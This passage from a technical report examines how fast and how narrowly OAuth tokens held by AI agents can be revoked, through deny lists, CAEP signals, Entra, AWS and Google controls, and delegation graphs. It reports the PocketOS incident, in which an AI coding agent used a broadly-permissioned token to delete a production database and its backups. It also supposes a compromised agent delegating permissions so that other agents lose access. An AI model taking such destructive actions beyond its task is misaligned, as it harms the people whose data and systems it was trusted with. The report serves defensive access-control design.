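- If the assistant revokes an access token, the server *may* cancel the refresh token too.

A server must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended. Even when the server reports success, a records service that checks JWTs locally will keep accepting the access token.

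A *deny list* closes this gap. The authorization server sends resource servers the identifiers (`jti`) of revoked tokens, and the resource servers reject any token on the list. They can delete each entry once the token would have expired, so short token lifetimes keep the list short. An IETF draft for a standard deny list expired without adoption, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026).

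A *status list* covers every token, including valid ones. In the IETF's Token Status List format, each token contains a web address and a position in the list published there. One bit at that position can show whether the token is still valid, so a list for 200,000 tokens is 25 kilobytes before compression. Resource servers download the whole list and keep it for a set time, so a revocation doesn't take effect there until the next download.

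Disabling Priya's account, or the assistant's client registration, stops the authorization server from issuing new tokens. Existing JWTs still work unless the records service also checks whether the account is active.

The company can also replace the key that signs its tokens. Resource servers download the matching public keys and store them, often for hours. Once they have all dropped the old key, every token it signed stops working, and the assistant needs new ones for all 400 salespeople. Replacing the key is excessive for one stolen token but necessary if a thief has the signing key itself, because the thief can then create tokens in anyone's name.

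The fastest way to stop the thief from using Priya's token may be to remove her access rights in the records service and leave the token alone. The service looks up her rights on every request, so the thief's next query will fail, but Priya's queries will fail too until someone restores her rights.

### Sending the news to the services

With *Shared Signals*, the authorization server notifies other services of changes, so they don't have to keep checking for them. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Framework* (2025) defines a *transmitter*, which sends signed messages about security events, and a *receiver*, which acts on them. The events can concern people, programs, devices or whole customer organisations. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event, including a revoked session, a changed credential and a change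 in risk level. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final specifications in September 2025.

At the invented company, the authorization server would be the transmitter and the records service the receiver. The message about Priya might read:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://records.company.example",
  "jti": "7be20c41",
  "iat": 1796479203,
  "sub_id": {
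    "format": "iss_sub",
    "iss": "https://login.company.example",
    "sub": "priya"
  },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1796479200,
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Access token found in a log file" }
    }
  }
}
```

The records service checks the signature and could then store a rule to reject any token for Priya issued before 2 p.m. It can still check tokens locally, with one extra comparison.

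Here the server creates the message three seconds after the revocation. In Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's own sample, the gap is 168 seconds. The format allows such a delay, though the sample isn't a measurement.

Delivery adds more time. The receiver collects messages at intervals by default, unless it requests that the transmitter push each one. A receiver that checks once a minute may receive notice of a revocation up to a minute late.

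*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft that lists the minimum features for compatible products, sets no deadline for a receiver to act on an event. It also requires support for only one of three uses: revoked sessions, changed credentials, or devices that no longer meet company rules. A product could therefore comply without handling revoked sessions. Kasselman and colleagues are stricter about agents. They say a service that learns of a revocation must stop relying on stored decisions and enforce the change "without undue delay", though they don't specify a time limit either.

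### The worst case

The longest time between the decision to revoke and the last request that succeeds is

*D* = min(*L*, *s* + *c*)

where *L* is the token's remaining life, *s* is the time the news takes to reach whatever makes the decision, and *c* is how long the resource server may rely on an old answer. If no news is ever sent, *D* is simply *L*. The formula assumes that the authorization server also refuses to issue new tokens.

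The last column of the table shows how many records a thief could copy during *D* with the assistant's machine token, at 1,000 a minute.

| Arrangement | *L* | *s* + *c* | *D* | Records copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, checked locally | 60 minutes | no signal | 60 minutes | 60,000 |
| 5-minute token, checked locally | 5 minutes | no signal | 5 minutes | 5,000 |
| 60-minute token, introspection answers kept for 30 seconds | 60 minutes | about 30 seconds | about 30 seconds | 500 |
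| 28-hour token, signal takes 15 minutes | 28 hours | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15,000 |
| 28-hour token, no signal | 28 hours | no signal | 28 hours | 200,000 |

None of these arrangements would reliably protect Priya's 500 records, which a thief can copy in 30 seconds.

The 5-minute figure may also be slightly low. Many services accept a token for a short time after it expires, in case their clocks differ from the authorization server's. With two minutes of leeway, a 5-minute token works for seven minutes.

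### Microsoft Entra

Entra issues self-contained access tokens and offers neither introspection nor the standard revocation request. According to Insinuator, which reports tests by the security company ERNW, an ordinary access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the user's account and revokes the refresh tokens.

Microsoft's remedy is *continuous access evaluation* (CAE), which builds on CAEP. Entra notifies participating services when Microsoft's risk detection flags a user, or when an administrator disables or deletes an account, resets its password, turns on multi-factor login for it or revokes all its refresh tokens. If a service then receives an old token, it refuses it and tells the program to get a new one, and Entra can make the user sign in again. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* says this may take up to 15 minutes.

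ERNW measured the delay three times for each combination of service and event, sending a request every 10 seconds until the service refused it:

| Service | Usual time until refusal |
|---|---|
| SharePoint Online and Teams | 10 to 40 seconds |
| Exchange Online | often up to 5 minutes |
| Microsoft Graph | a few seconds to several minutes |

Three measurements are too few for a reliable average, but they are within Microsoft's 15 minutes. Requests from a forbidden network address failed immediately at all four services. Insinuator takes this as evidence that the signalling works, but the result is weak evidence of how fast events travel, because the services already have a copy of the location rules and can check the address themselves.

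CAE's limited coverage is a bigger problem than its speed. Of 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect, only 33 supported CAE. ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Resource Manager, Azure Storage or Azure Key Vault, and Storm-3168 attacked storage accounts and a key vault. The program requesting a token also decides whether to use CAE, so a thief with a refresh token that isn't tied to a device can ask for an ordinary access token, which CAE events don't reliably stop.

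CAE can even let a thief use a stolen token for longer. Microsoft lets CAE tokens last up to 28 hours because it expects events to end access when necessary. If no such event occurs, a thief could use the token until it expires. In ERNW's sample, only 7 of the 33 services issued these longer tokens. An administrator can bring the lifetime back to 60–90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

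Some changes take much longer than 15 minutes. If an administrator removes Priya from a group, the change may not take effect for up to a day, according to Microsoft, which advises revoking her sessions if the change is urgent. If an administrator disables an account by mistake and immediately re-enables it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it again, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

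### Machine identities and agents in Entra

Coverage is narrower still for programs that act as themselves. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, CAE works only for their requests to Microsoft Graph, and only if the developer has opted in. It doesn't cover *managed identities*, whose credentials Azure manages. Access ends when the service principal is disabled, deleted or found to be high-risk.

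An administrator who suspects a theft can trigger that last event by marking the service principal as compromised, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). But this ends existing access only if the program's token supports CAE.

michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a test in which the tester deleted the service principal of Graph Explorer, a Microsoft tool for trying out requests, and could still use its token almost a day later. This was one undated test with a user's token, and the tester first guessed that a licensing restriction was the cause, so it doesn't show how Entra behaves in general. But it suggests that a company should test revocation before it needs it.

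According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, disabling an agent's identity stops the agent from getting new tokens, but the page does not mention tokens it already has. In a Compass Security test described in *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), an agent's token lasted 599 seconds. If that lifetime is typical and no signal arrives to end access sooner, a disabled agent could keep working for about 10 minutes.

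Microsoft lists two of the better protections for users, location conditions and the rule for how often users must sign in, among the controls that do not apply to agent identities. When an agent acts on behalf of a user, the location rules do apply, but according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, they check where the user signs in, not where the agent runs. None of Entra's access policies apply to an agent that uses an API key.

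### AWS and Google

On AWS, a program usually gets access by taking on a *role*, a named set of permissions, and receiving temporary credentials that last between 15 minutes and 12 hours. AWS can't cancel these credentials individually, but an administrator can press a button that adds a rule to the role, denying every request from sessions that began before a cutoff time. AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future so the rule also covers sessions that start while it is still spreading through AWS's systems.

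This works for machine identities as well as people, because AWS checks the role's rules on each request. It also interrupts every legitimate program using the role until that program starts a new session. A thief who can still take on the role can start a new session too.

Deleting a stolen service account key in Google Cloud stops the thief from requesting more tokens, but any tokens the thief already has will work until they expire, normally within an hour. To stop those tokens sooner, an administrator has to disable or delete the whole service account, which also cuts off the legitimate programs that use it.

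### Can a short lifetime replace revocation?

Kasselman and colleagues call short-lived credentials an alternative to explicit revocation, because these credentials expire quickly and programs can renew them automatically. Their draft also says that services *may* subscribe to Shared Signals and *should* restrict access when a relevant signal arrives. Lodderstedt and colleagues had already suggested short-lived access tokens as one way to limit how long a revocation takes. South, by contrast, wants agents' credentials to be promptly revocable.

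Microsoft tried shorter credential lifetimes but gave them up as a general solution. It calls them a "blunt object" that made its services less reliable without removing the risk. These drawbacks are real, though Microsoft doesn't publish the results of its experiment and has a competing product to promote.

Suppose each of the 400 sessions at the invented company sends the records service one request a second. The authorization server would renew a token about every nine seconds if tokens last 60 minutes, and about 1.3 tokens a second if they last 5 minutes. Introspection would require 400 checks a second, or about 13 if the records service caches each answer for 30 seconds. Server load is therefore a weak objection to short token lifetimes at a company of this size, though the load grows if each agent needs separate tokens for many services.

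Outages are a better objection. Suppose the assistant renews every token halfway through its life and the authorization server fails for 10 minutes. Tokens that last 60 minutes always have at least 30 left, so nobody notices. With 5-minute tokens, every session stops within five minutes. With introspection, every session stops within about 30 seconds, unless the records service accepts tokens it can't check. Accepting them would let people keep working, but an attacker who could overload the authorization server could then keep using a revoked token.

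An outage can also delay revocation. If the authorization server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, Lodderstedt and colleagues require the client to assume the token still exists, and the client may have to try again later. Resource servers that already have a deny list can keep enforcing it, but they won't receive new revocations.

Short lifetimes can limit a thief's access even if nobody notices the theft. A thief who copies a 5-minute token from a log file loses access within five minutes, while a signal helps only after somebody decides to send one. But a thief who can renew the token keeps access until someone revokes the refresh token or disables the client. Short lifetimes are therefore not a full alternative to explicit revocation, at least for credentials that a thief can renew.

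Detection often takes much longer than any of the delays above. In the Drift case, about 12 days passed between the first thefts and the revocation. Reducing *D* from an hour to 30 seconds would have shortened that period by about a third of one percent.

The delay matters far more when software detects an attack immediately. The destructive part of Storm-3168 lasted about seven minutes. If a monitor had raised the alarm after one minute and automatically stopped new tokens, an attacker with a fresh 5-minute token could still have continued until six minutes in. A 30-second delay would have stopped the attacker after a minute and a half.

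## What is cut off when access is revoked per session, per machine or per exchange?

An authorization server can revoke only what it can identify. If the invented company's server keeps one record for the assistant and can't tell its users or machines apart, an administrator can stop one thief only by cutting off all 400 salespeople. The company therefore has to set up finer identifiers before a theft, and which ones it needs depends on the kind of credential.

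| Credential | Natural unit | Identifier the server needs | Who can revoke it | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-delegated | a session or a grant | a session or grant ID stored with each token | the user, the client or an administrator | Priya's use of the assistant | the other 399 people's use |
| Machine | a machine or the whole client | a separate client ID or key for each machine | an administrator | the 40 sessions on that machine | the other 360 sessions |
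| On-behalf-of | an exchange | the IDs of the new token and its subject token | the client that made the exchange, or an administrator | one call, or a few minutes of calls | Priya's session, including further exchanges |

### Ending one session or one grant

Priya's session starts when she signs in to the assistant on a device. Her grant is the recorded approval behind that session, and one grant can cover several sessions. Suppose she starts an overnight job from her laptop and then loses her phone, which is also signed in. She can end the phone's session and leave the job running, whereas ending the grant would also stop the job and require her to approve the assistant again.

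To end only the phone's session, the server has to track which refresh token belongs to which session. Red Hat's bug report *When using the token revocation endpoint with refresh-token* describes a fault in Keycloak, an open-source authorization server, where revoking one refresh token ended all of that user's sessions with the same client. With that bug, revoking the phone's token would also have stopped Priya's overnight job.

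The standard revocation request, defined by Lodderstedt and colleagues, covers one token at a time and must come from the client that received the token. A security team that finds Priya's token in a log file therefore can't send the request without the assistant's credentials, and the assistant can't revoke a token it no longer has a copy of. The server also reports success when the token is invalid, so a team that pastes in only half the token gets the same response as if it had revoked the whole token.

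*Grant Management for OAuth 2.0* (Lodderstedt, Low and Postnikov, 2023) proposes a more direct method. Each grant gets an identifier, `grant_id`, and the client can end the grant without a copy of the stolen token by sending a DELETE request to the grant's web address. The server must then cancel every refresh token from the grant and should cancel the access tokens too.

Their draft also lets one user have several grants with the same client at once, which Australia's data-sharing rules already require. The company could use this to give Priya's overnight job its own grant. But the draft dates from May 2023 and appears to be inactive, so many servers may not support it.

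### Ending one machine

Suppose an attacker breaks into one of the company's 10 machines. If all 10 share one client secret, the administrator has to replace it on every machine, and all 400 people lose the assistant until their machine has the new secret.

Many authorization servers let a client have two valid secrets for a while, so that its machines can switch to the new secret one at a time. This avoids the interruption, but the thief's copy keeps working until the administrator withdraws the old secret. If the switch takes 20 minutes and the assistant uses a machine credential, a thief who copies 1,000 records a minute gets another 20,000.

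If each machine has its own credential, the administrator can disable the third machine's and stop only its 40 sessions. The other nine machines can then take on four or five of its users each. There are two common ways to set this up:

- The company can register each machine as a separate client. Disabling one client then also makes its refresh tokens useless. But a refresh token works only for the client that received it, so the 40 users have to approve the assistant again when they move to another machine.
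- The company can keep one client and give it 10 keys. Any machine can then use any user's refresh token, so people can move without a new approval. But if the administrator removes only the third machine's key, the refresh tokens stored there stay valid, and an attacker who later steals another machine's key can use the copies.

With 10 keys, the administrator should therefore also cancel the 40 refresh tokens after a break-in, which requires a record of which machine held them. The 40 users then have to approve the assistant again. Sharing one client spares them from doing so only when a machine fails without being broken into.

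Entra's blueprints make this separation harder, because a blueprint's credential works for every agent made from it. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), one blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, and developers can't add credentials to individual identities. If the company made one identity per machine from a single blueprint and disabled the third machine's, an attacker with the blueprint's secret could still sign in as the other nine. The company would need a blueprint for each machine to give each one its own secret.

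Auth0, which sells login and authorization services, complains in *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) that companies can't revoke "a single agent run" without revoking the whole service account. Its example is PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026, an AI coding agent working on a routine task there found a token with broad permissions and used it to delete the production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds. Auth0 wants administrators to be able to block an agent from writing to a database for 10 minutes without suspending its other access. That would help in a slower incident, but nobody at PocketOS could have revoked anything in nine seconds. A token without permission to delete the database would have prevented the loss.

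### Ending one exchange

Suppose the records service accidentally logs the token that the assistant obtained by exchanging Priya's subject token. Revoking the logged token makes one call fail, or a few if the assistant was reusing it. The assistant then exchanges her subject token again and continues, so she may not notice.

A thief who has Priya's subject token can also keep getting new tokens after a single exchange is revoked. Some servers make it hard for the thief to request an exchange directly. According to Keycloak's *Configuring and using token exchange*, only a client with its own credentials can make an exchange, and the subject token must name that client in its audience, unless the client is exchanging its own token. But the thief can still get the assistant to make the exchange, so revoking a single exchange is enough only if the exchanged token is all that leaked.

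Revoking a single exchange may also fail. Red Hat's *Cannot revoke access token generated by Standard Token Exchange* reports that Keycloak 26.4.0 did not revoke an exchanged access token because it couldn't find the user's session. When the tester checked the token's validity on the same server, the result was active. A company that plans to revoke exchanges should test this on its own server first.

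### Matching the revocation to the theft

The table below shows which revocations would stop which thefts at the invented company. *Under* means the thief keeps some access (under-revocation), and *over* means people lose access they should have kept (over-revocation). The table assumes revocations take effect immediately and ending a session also ends every token exchanged from it.

| What the thief has | Revoke one exchanged token | Revoke Priya's session | Revoke machine 3 and its 40 sessions | Revoke the whole client |
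|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exchanged token of Priya's | Exact | Over: Priya has to sign in again | Over: 40 people stop | Over: 400 people stop |
| Priya's subject token | Under: the thief gets another exchanged token | Exact | Over: 39 other people stop | Over: 399 other people stop |
| Machine 3's own key and its 40 users' tokens | Under | Under: 39 people's tokens still work | Exact | Over: 360 other people stop |
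| A machine credential that all 10 machines share | Under | Under | Under: the secret works without machine 3 | Over: 400 people stop, but nothing smaller stops the thief |

A stolen refresh token belongs in the same row as the subject token, because the thief can use either to get more access tokens.

After the break-in at machine 3, the administrator has to revoke the 40 sessions as well as the machine's key. If the administrator revoked only the key, an attacker who had copied the users' subject tokens could send them to the assistant on any of the other nine machines and keep reading those users' records. This would be both under-revocation and over-revocation, because the 40 users would lose their machine while the attacker kept access.

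With the shared secret, the server can't distinguish the thief from the nine untouched machines. It must either let the thief keep access or cut off machines that ought to keep working.

An administrator often doesn't know which row applies. If Priya's exchanged token turns up in a log file, her subject token may be in another file on the same machine. When in doubt, ending her session is usually the better choice, because she only has to sign in again. Cutting off 360 people who may not be affected is harder to justify, unless the attacker might have reached other machines.

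### Why an exchanged token can outlive its subject token

Suppose the administrator revokes Priya's subject token two minutes after the assistant exchanged it for a five-minute token. The new token may work for another three minutes, or access may continue much longer if the server issued a refresh token with it.

The standard allows this. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no "tight linkage" between the tokens. They leave each implementation to decide whether revoking the subject token also revokes the new one. Revoking the subject token will therefore stop a thief who holds the new token on some servers that follow the standard, but not on others.

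Keycloak does some of each, depending on what the assistant received:

- If it received only an access token, revoking the subject token has no effect on the new one. Keycloak considers tracking these tokens too much overhead and tells administrators to give them short lifetimes.
- If it received a refresh token, revoking the subject token cancels that refresh token and any further exchanges made from it. It also cancels every other refresh token that the assistant has in the same user session.

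The longer-lived credential therefore gets the better protection, which seems the right priority. But revoking every refresh token in the session can cut off more access than necessary. If the assistant has one refresh token for Priya's overnight job and another for her calendar, she loses both.

Keycloak expects the subject token to be valid when the revocation request arrives. An administrator who responds two hours after the theft may have only an expired token, and would then have to find another access token that the same client received in the same session.

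Keycloak is also testing a form of exchange that names both the user and the agent. It issues no refresh token, and the new access token carries no session identifier. A service told to reject everything from Priya's session could not match such a token to that session, so it would have to reject all of Priya's tokens or wait for this one to expire.

### What a server has to record

To carry a revocation over from one token to the next, the authorization server needs a record of each exchange. For Priya's question about contracts, it might contain:

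```
{
  "token": "e5a1",
  "parent": "b72c",
  "grant": "priya-assistant-1",
  "session": "laptop-4471",
  "client": "sales-assistant",
  "machine": "machine-3",
  "task": "contracts-question",
  "expires": 1796468700
}
```

Here `parent` is the identifier of the subject token. To revoke that token and everything that came from it, the server would:

1. Mark `b72c` as revoked and refuse any further exchange of it.
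2. Find every record with `b72c` as its parent, then every record with one of those tokens as its parent, and so on.
3. Cancel those tokens and notify the services that accept them.

The server has to block new exchanges before it looks for existing tokens, or it could miss an exchange made between the two steps. An exchange already in progress can cause the same problem, so the server also has to check the subject token's status at the moment it saves the new record.

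Following parents doesn't always find every token from a session. Priya's browser gets a new subject token every hour, and tokens exchanged from the old one and the new one have different parents. The server can revoke both sets by revoking every token with the session `laptop-4471`. An administrator could use the record's other fields the same way to revoke by machine or by task.

A service that checks tokens locally has no access to the server's records. If the company copied the session identifier into each exchanged token, the records service could reject all of a session's tokens with one rule. Otherwise the server has to send the records service a list of individual tokens to reject.

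This company's server has little data to store. If 400 sessions each need a new five-minute token as soon as the previous one expires, the server makes 80 exchanges a minute and has about 400 live exchanged tokens at any time. It can delete the records of expired tokens once no live token depends on them, though investigators may want to keep a copy. Keycloak's objection about overhead is stronger for a server that has millions of users or doesn't store access tokens.

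To process a revocation correctly, a system must record where each permission came from as well as who has access now. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents, the second of which has permission to export data. In one version it got this permission only through the first agent, and in the other it also has a separate grant from the organisation. A list of current permissions would be the same in both versions, but if the organisation revokes the first agent's access, the second agent must keep its permission only if it has the separate grant.

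Choi and colleagues prove that this problem grows quickly. For a single permission shared among *N* agents or people, at least

2^(*N*(*N*−1)/2)

different histories can agree on who can reach whom through chains of grants, yet require different decisions after some later revocation. With 10 agents, that is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. Storing the distinction takes only 45 bits, so a database can do it easily, but the server has to save the information when each grant happens because it can't work it out later.

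The researchers also tested whether language models could make these decisions. They gave four open-weight models 16 pairs of cases like the one above, with a short extract of the events. Each model got both answers right in at most 2 of the 16 pairs. When the prompt also included the correct decision from a trusted source, the models got 15 or 16 pairs right. The extract didn't always contain enough information to decide, so this is not a fair test of the models' reasoning. The results still support keeping the record in the authorization server and having the agent ask for a decision.

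### All of a user's tokens, or all of a client's

If Priya's laptop has malware on it, the company may want to sign her out of everything. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request for this. A security tool or the company's identity provider sends the authorization server an identifier for the user, such as an email address. The server must cancel all of that user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before it issues new tokens. It should also cancel access tokens, but Parecki accepts that this isn't always feasible. A success reply means only that the process has started.

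Anyone who can send this request can also log people out maliciously, perhaps the whole sales team at once. Parecki therefore advises giving the caller a credential that can only send this request, and only for the users the caller is responsible for.

The effect of the request depends on which type of credential the assistant uses. With user-delegated or on-behalf-of credentials, it cuts off the assistant and every other program that gets Priya's tokens from the same server, such as her email app. With a machine credential, the assistant can still read her customers' records, because its tokens don't identify her.

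The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF. The latest version, from February 2026, expired in August, and Parecki has not replaced it.

There is no standard request for revoking all of a client's tokens at once, according to *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft from August. In the draft's example, Bob has a home hub that controls his lights, thermostat and coffee maker. When he sells his house, he wants to end all the hub's permissions with one action. The standard request revokes only one token at a time, so he depends on whatever the maker of his authorization server has built.

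Bob's case also shows why "all of a client's tokens" needs a careful definition. If the manufacturer registered every hub it sold as one client, revoking that client's tokens would cut off access to other families' coffee makers too. Bob needs to revoke only the tokens issued to the hub for his account. To allow this, the server must record both the user and the client for each token, and also the particular hub if Bob has another in a second home.

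Chen and colleagues call the missing request a major security failure, partly because a company under attack might have to make thousands of separate calls. At a company of 400 people, a program could make those calls in seconds. The bigger problem is that the security team would need a copy of every token and the credentials of every client that received one.

Many servers avoid this problem with their own controls. Ping Identity's PingFederate server, for example, lets administrators look up and revoke grants by client or by user. These controls have no common format, so a company with three authorization servers may need three different procedures, and a security tool has to support each of them.

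### One permission

Suppose Priya wants the assistant to keep reading her customer records but no longer see her calendar. The standard revocation request can't remove just one scope, but she can end the whole grant and approve a new one without calendar access.

The grant management draft by Lodderstedt and colleagues describes a tidier way to do this. The client asks the server to `replace` the grant's permissions, Priya approves the shorter list, and the grant keeps its identifier. The server cancels the old refresh tokens, but the draft doesn't require it to cancel old access tokens at this point, so one with the calendar scope might work until it expires. The method is also unsuitable for an emergency at night because Priya has to be there to approve the change.

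An administrator can sometimes remove a permission from many agents at once. Microsoft says, for example, that if a company has several sales assistants made from one blueprint in Entra, the administrator can revoke a single permission for all of them. This would help the invented company if attackers were misusing the calendar service. All 400 people would lose calendar answers but could still ask about their customers.

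### One task

People usually think of an agent's work in terms of tasks rather than tokens. In another example from Chen and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. It reads her calendar, checks the weather and looks for parks. On Tuesday it asks for permission to book one and add the event to her calendar. Alice should be able to cancel the picnic and end all its permissions at once, without disturbing the assistant's other work for her.

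No standard request revokes access for a single task. The assistant may have used one token for several tasks or several tokens for one task, and the authorization server has no record of which tokens belong to which task. Chen and colleagues note that the application would have to keep its own list of tasks and tokens. If the assistant splits a task among several agents, there is also no standard way to group their permissions and revoke them together.

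The invented company could get close to this with existing methods. When Priya starts the overnight job, the assistant would make a separate exchange for it, and the authorization server would save a task identifier in the record. If she cancels the job, the server revokes every token with that identifier, and the assistant can still work on her question about contracts.

Cancelling a single task works only if the assistant never uses the same token for two tasks. If the overnight job and the contracts question share a token, the server has to stop both or neither. A compromised assistant could also label its requests with the wrong task, so the server should refuse to exchange a token from one task for a token in another. Cancelling a task can stop unwanted work, but it doesn't deal with a stolen session, because a thief who has Priya's subject token can start a new task.

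### What agent platforms offer now

Okta, which sells identity management software, announced Universal Logout for AI Agents, which it says can "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent misbehaves. Its support documentation describes a more limited "kill switch" that requires an administrator to manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server. Okta says existing tokens then stay valid until they expire, unless the administrator explicitly revokes them. Automatic triggers are planned but not yet available.

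The announcement and the support documentation may describe different features, but a company should plan around the support documentation until it has tested what the announcement describes. It should also check what else uses the authorization server it would disable, because any other agents that get their tokens there will stop too.

Microsoft offers controls of several sizes in Entra. An administrator can disable one agent identity or a whole blueprint, or use policies that cover the entire tenant:

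- Blocking all agent identities stops every agent that signs in with one, including those the company didn't create.
- Blocking agents that have their own user accounts stops them from getting tokens for those accounts.
- Blocking people from signing in to agents stops agents from acting on their behalf, but leaves agents that work on their own unaffected.

At the invented company, the policy that blocks people from signing in would stop all 400 salespeople from using an on-behalf-of assistant, along with every other agent they sign in to. It would not stop a thief using a stolen machine credential. Microsoft recommends running each policy in report-only mode first to see what it would affect. That is sensible for a planned change, but a company that waits until an attack to run this test gives the thief more time.

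Microsoft also warns that blocking agent identities can make some of its own products fail and may push teams to build agents with ordinary application identities instead. Those agents would be harder to find in the next incident.

Auth0's Token Vault lets access be revoked in a smaller unit, a user's connection to one outside service. The vault keeps the refresh token and gives the agent short-lived access tokens through exchanges. According to Auth0, revoking the connection stops all future exchanges immediately and leaves the rest of the system running. Priya could disconnect her calendar this way and keep the assistant's access to her customer records, though an access token the assistant already has may still work for a few more minutes.

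None of these controls can end just one task. A company that wants to cancel Priya's overnight job without ending her session has to keep its own list of tasks and tokens.

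## What keeps working after revocation when agents delegate or queue work?

Suppose the invented company does keep such a list, and Priya cancels her overnight job at 2 a.m. By then the assistant may have given other agents permission to do parts of the job, and those agents may have passed the permission on. The assistant may also have queued instructions for another program to carry out later. Revoking the assistant's own tokens may not stop either the other agents or the queued work.

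### Rights that someone has passed on

Database designers met this problem long before AI agents. A user who could read a table could often let a colleague read it too, so the designers had to decide what the colleague kept when the user lost access. Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations: A Classification*, sorted the possible answers by three questions, which Cramer and Casini explain in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*:

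| Question | Narrower answer | Wider answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to rights the person passed on? | *Local*: other people keep them | *Global*: they end too |
| What if someone else also gave the person this right? | *Weak*: the person keeps that grant | *Strong*: that grant ends too, if whoever made it depends on the revoker |
| Can someone grant the right again? | *Delete*: yes | *Negative*: a standing refusal overrides any new grant until somebody lifts it |

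The three questions have two possible answers each, which gives eight kinds of revocation. The right one depends on the reason for revoking. It makes sense to keep the permissions an employee gave colleagues when that employee moves to another department, but those permissions are suspect if the employee abused their access. Similarly, the agents that the sales assistant delegated to can keep working if the company replaces the assistant with a newer version, but they probably shouldn't if an attacker controlled it.

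Cramer and Casini found several faults in the original definitions, one of which matters more for agents than for people. Suppose an administrator lets both the sales assistant and the scheduling agent read contracts, then makes a strong, global revocation against the assistant. The scheduling agent should keep its access, which came directly from the administrator. But under the original definitions, it loses that access if the assistant passed it the same permission just before the revocation. A compromised agent could therefore cut off other agents by delegating to them before it is revoked.

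OAuth's token exchange standard leaves the first question in the table to each server.

### Which agents should lose access?

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out the weak, global case for agents. They treat delegations as arrows in a graph that starts from one or more trusted *roots*, such as the company itself. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a root. When somebody withdraws a delegation *e* from the graph *G*, the agents that should lose access are

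*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

These are the agents that a root could reach before the withdrawal but can't reach after it.

In the graph below, the sales and billing assistants both use a document agent that searches contracts, and the document agent uses a translation agent:

```
company → sales assistant   → document agent → translation agent
company → billing assistant → document agent
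```

If the company withdraws the sales assistant's delegation to the document agent, no agent should lose access, because the path through the billing assistant remains. A *cascade*, which revokes the recipient and everything below it, would stop both the document agent and the translation agent, so the billing team would lose its contract searches.

The opposite mistake can happen when a delegation crosses into another organisation. Suppose there is no billing assistant, and an outside supplier runs the translation agent:

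```
company → sales assistant → document agent → translation agent (supplier)
```

Withdrawing the same delegation should now stop both agents. But if the revocation cascades only through the company's own systems, it stops the document agent, and the translation agent can keep using its access.

Withdrawing several delegations at once can remove agents that no single withdrawal would remove. In the graph with the billing assistant, withdrawing either assistant's delegation to the document agent removes no agents, because the other path survives. Withdrawing both removes the document agent and the translation agent. A program that works out each withdrawal separately from the original graph leaves both agents running. Liu and colleagues tested this method on 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. A program can avoid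 the error by removing all the withdrawn arrows before it checks which agents are still reachable, or by processing the withdrawals one by one and updating the graph each time.

The calculation also has to be done for each permission. If the billing assistant let the document agent read only invoices, the document agent should keep access to the invoices and lose access to the sales contracts.

### What the VERA tests show

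Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They recorded the delegations in the resulting 500 traces and replayed them under different revocation rules. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had received authority from more than one other agent.

The next test used 320 withdrawals chosen to leave a shared agent with another source of authority. In all 320, the proposed rule preserved the shared agent and a cascade revoked it. This result follows from the definitions, so it mostly confirms that the program works as designed. A wider comparison of 1,960 single withdrawals is more informative. A cascade removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of them. A cascade confined to one organisation did so in 49%, but it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed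 into another organisation.

These percentages don't measure how common the problem is in real use, because the researchers designed the workflows themselves. Of the 25 combinations, 18 are versions of one customer-support system, and the 20 repeats test whether the software is stable without adding new workflows. The researchers also extracted 47 graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs had a step with more than one predecessor. That suggests sharing is not rare, but the graphs record only the order in which steps can run, and one agent can run after another without getting any permission from it.

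The rule works across organisations only if each has trustworthy information about the others' delegations. In the VERA design, the organisation behind the delegating agent signs the delegation, and the organisation behind the receiving agent signs a complete list of the delegations it has accepted. A service that holds these records can work out which agents have lost authority without contacting a central server. In the tests, the software rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorised signers and all 260 attempts to hide a surviving delegation.

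The design doesn't communicate revocations, so the delays described earlier still apply. It also assumes that one source of authority is enough. If company policy requires both sales and billing to approve a contract search, withdrawing either approval should stop the document agent, but the formula would allow it to continue while the other approval remains.

### Can a language model keep the record?

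Besides the short extracts described earlier, Choi and colleagues tested telling the agents about each grant and revocation and relying on the language model to remember them. They again used paired cases that need opposite decisions, so random guessing would get both right in about a quarter of pairs.

GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right when given the complete history. It got none right when given a 256-token summary, but the two summaries in each pair were identical, so no model could have told them apart. This is a good reason not to summarise an agent's permission history.

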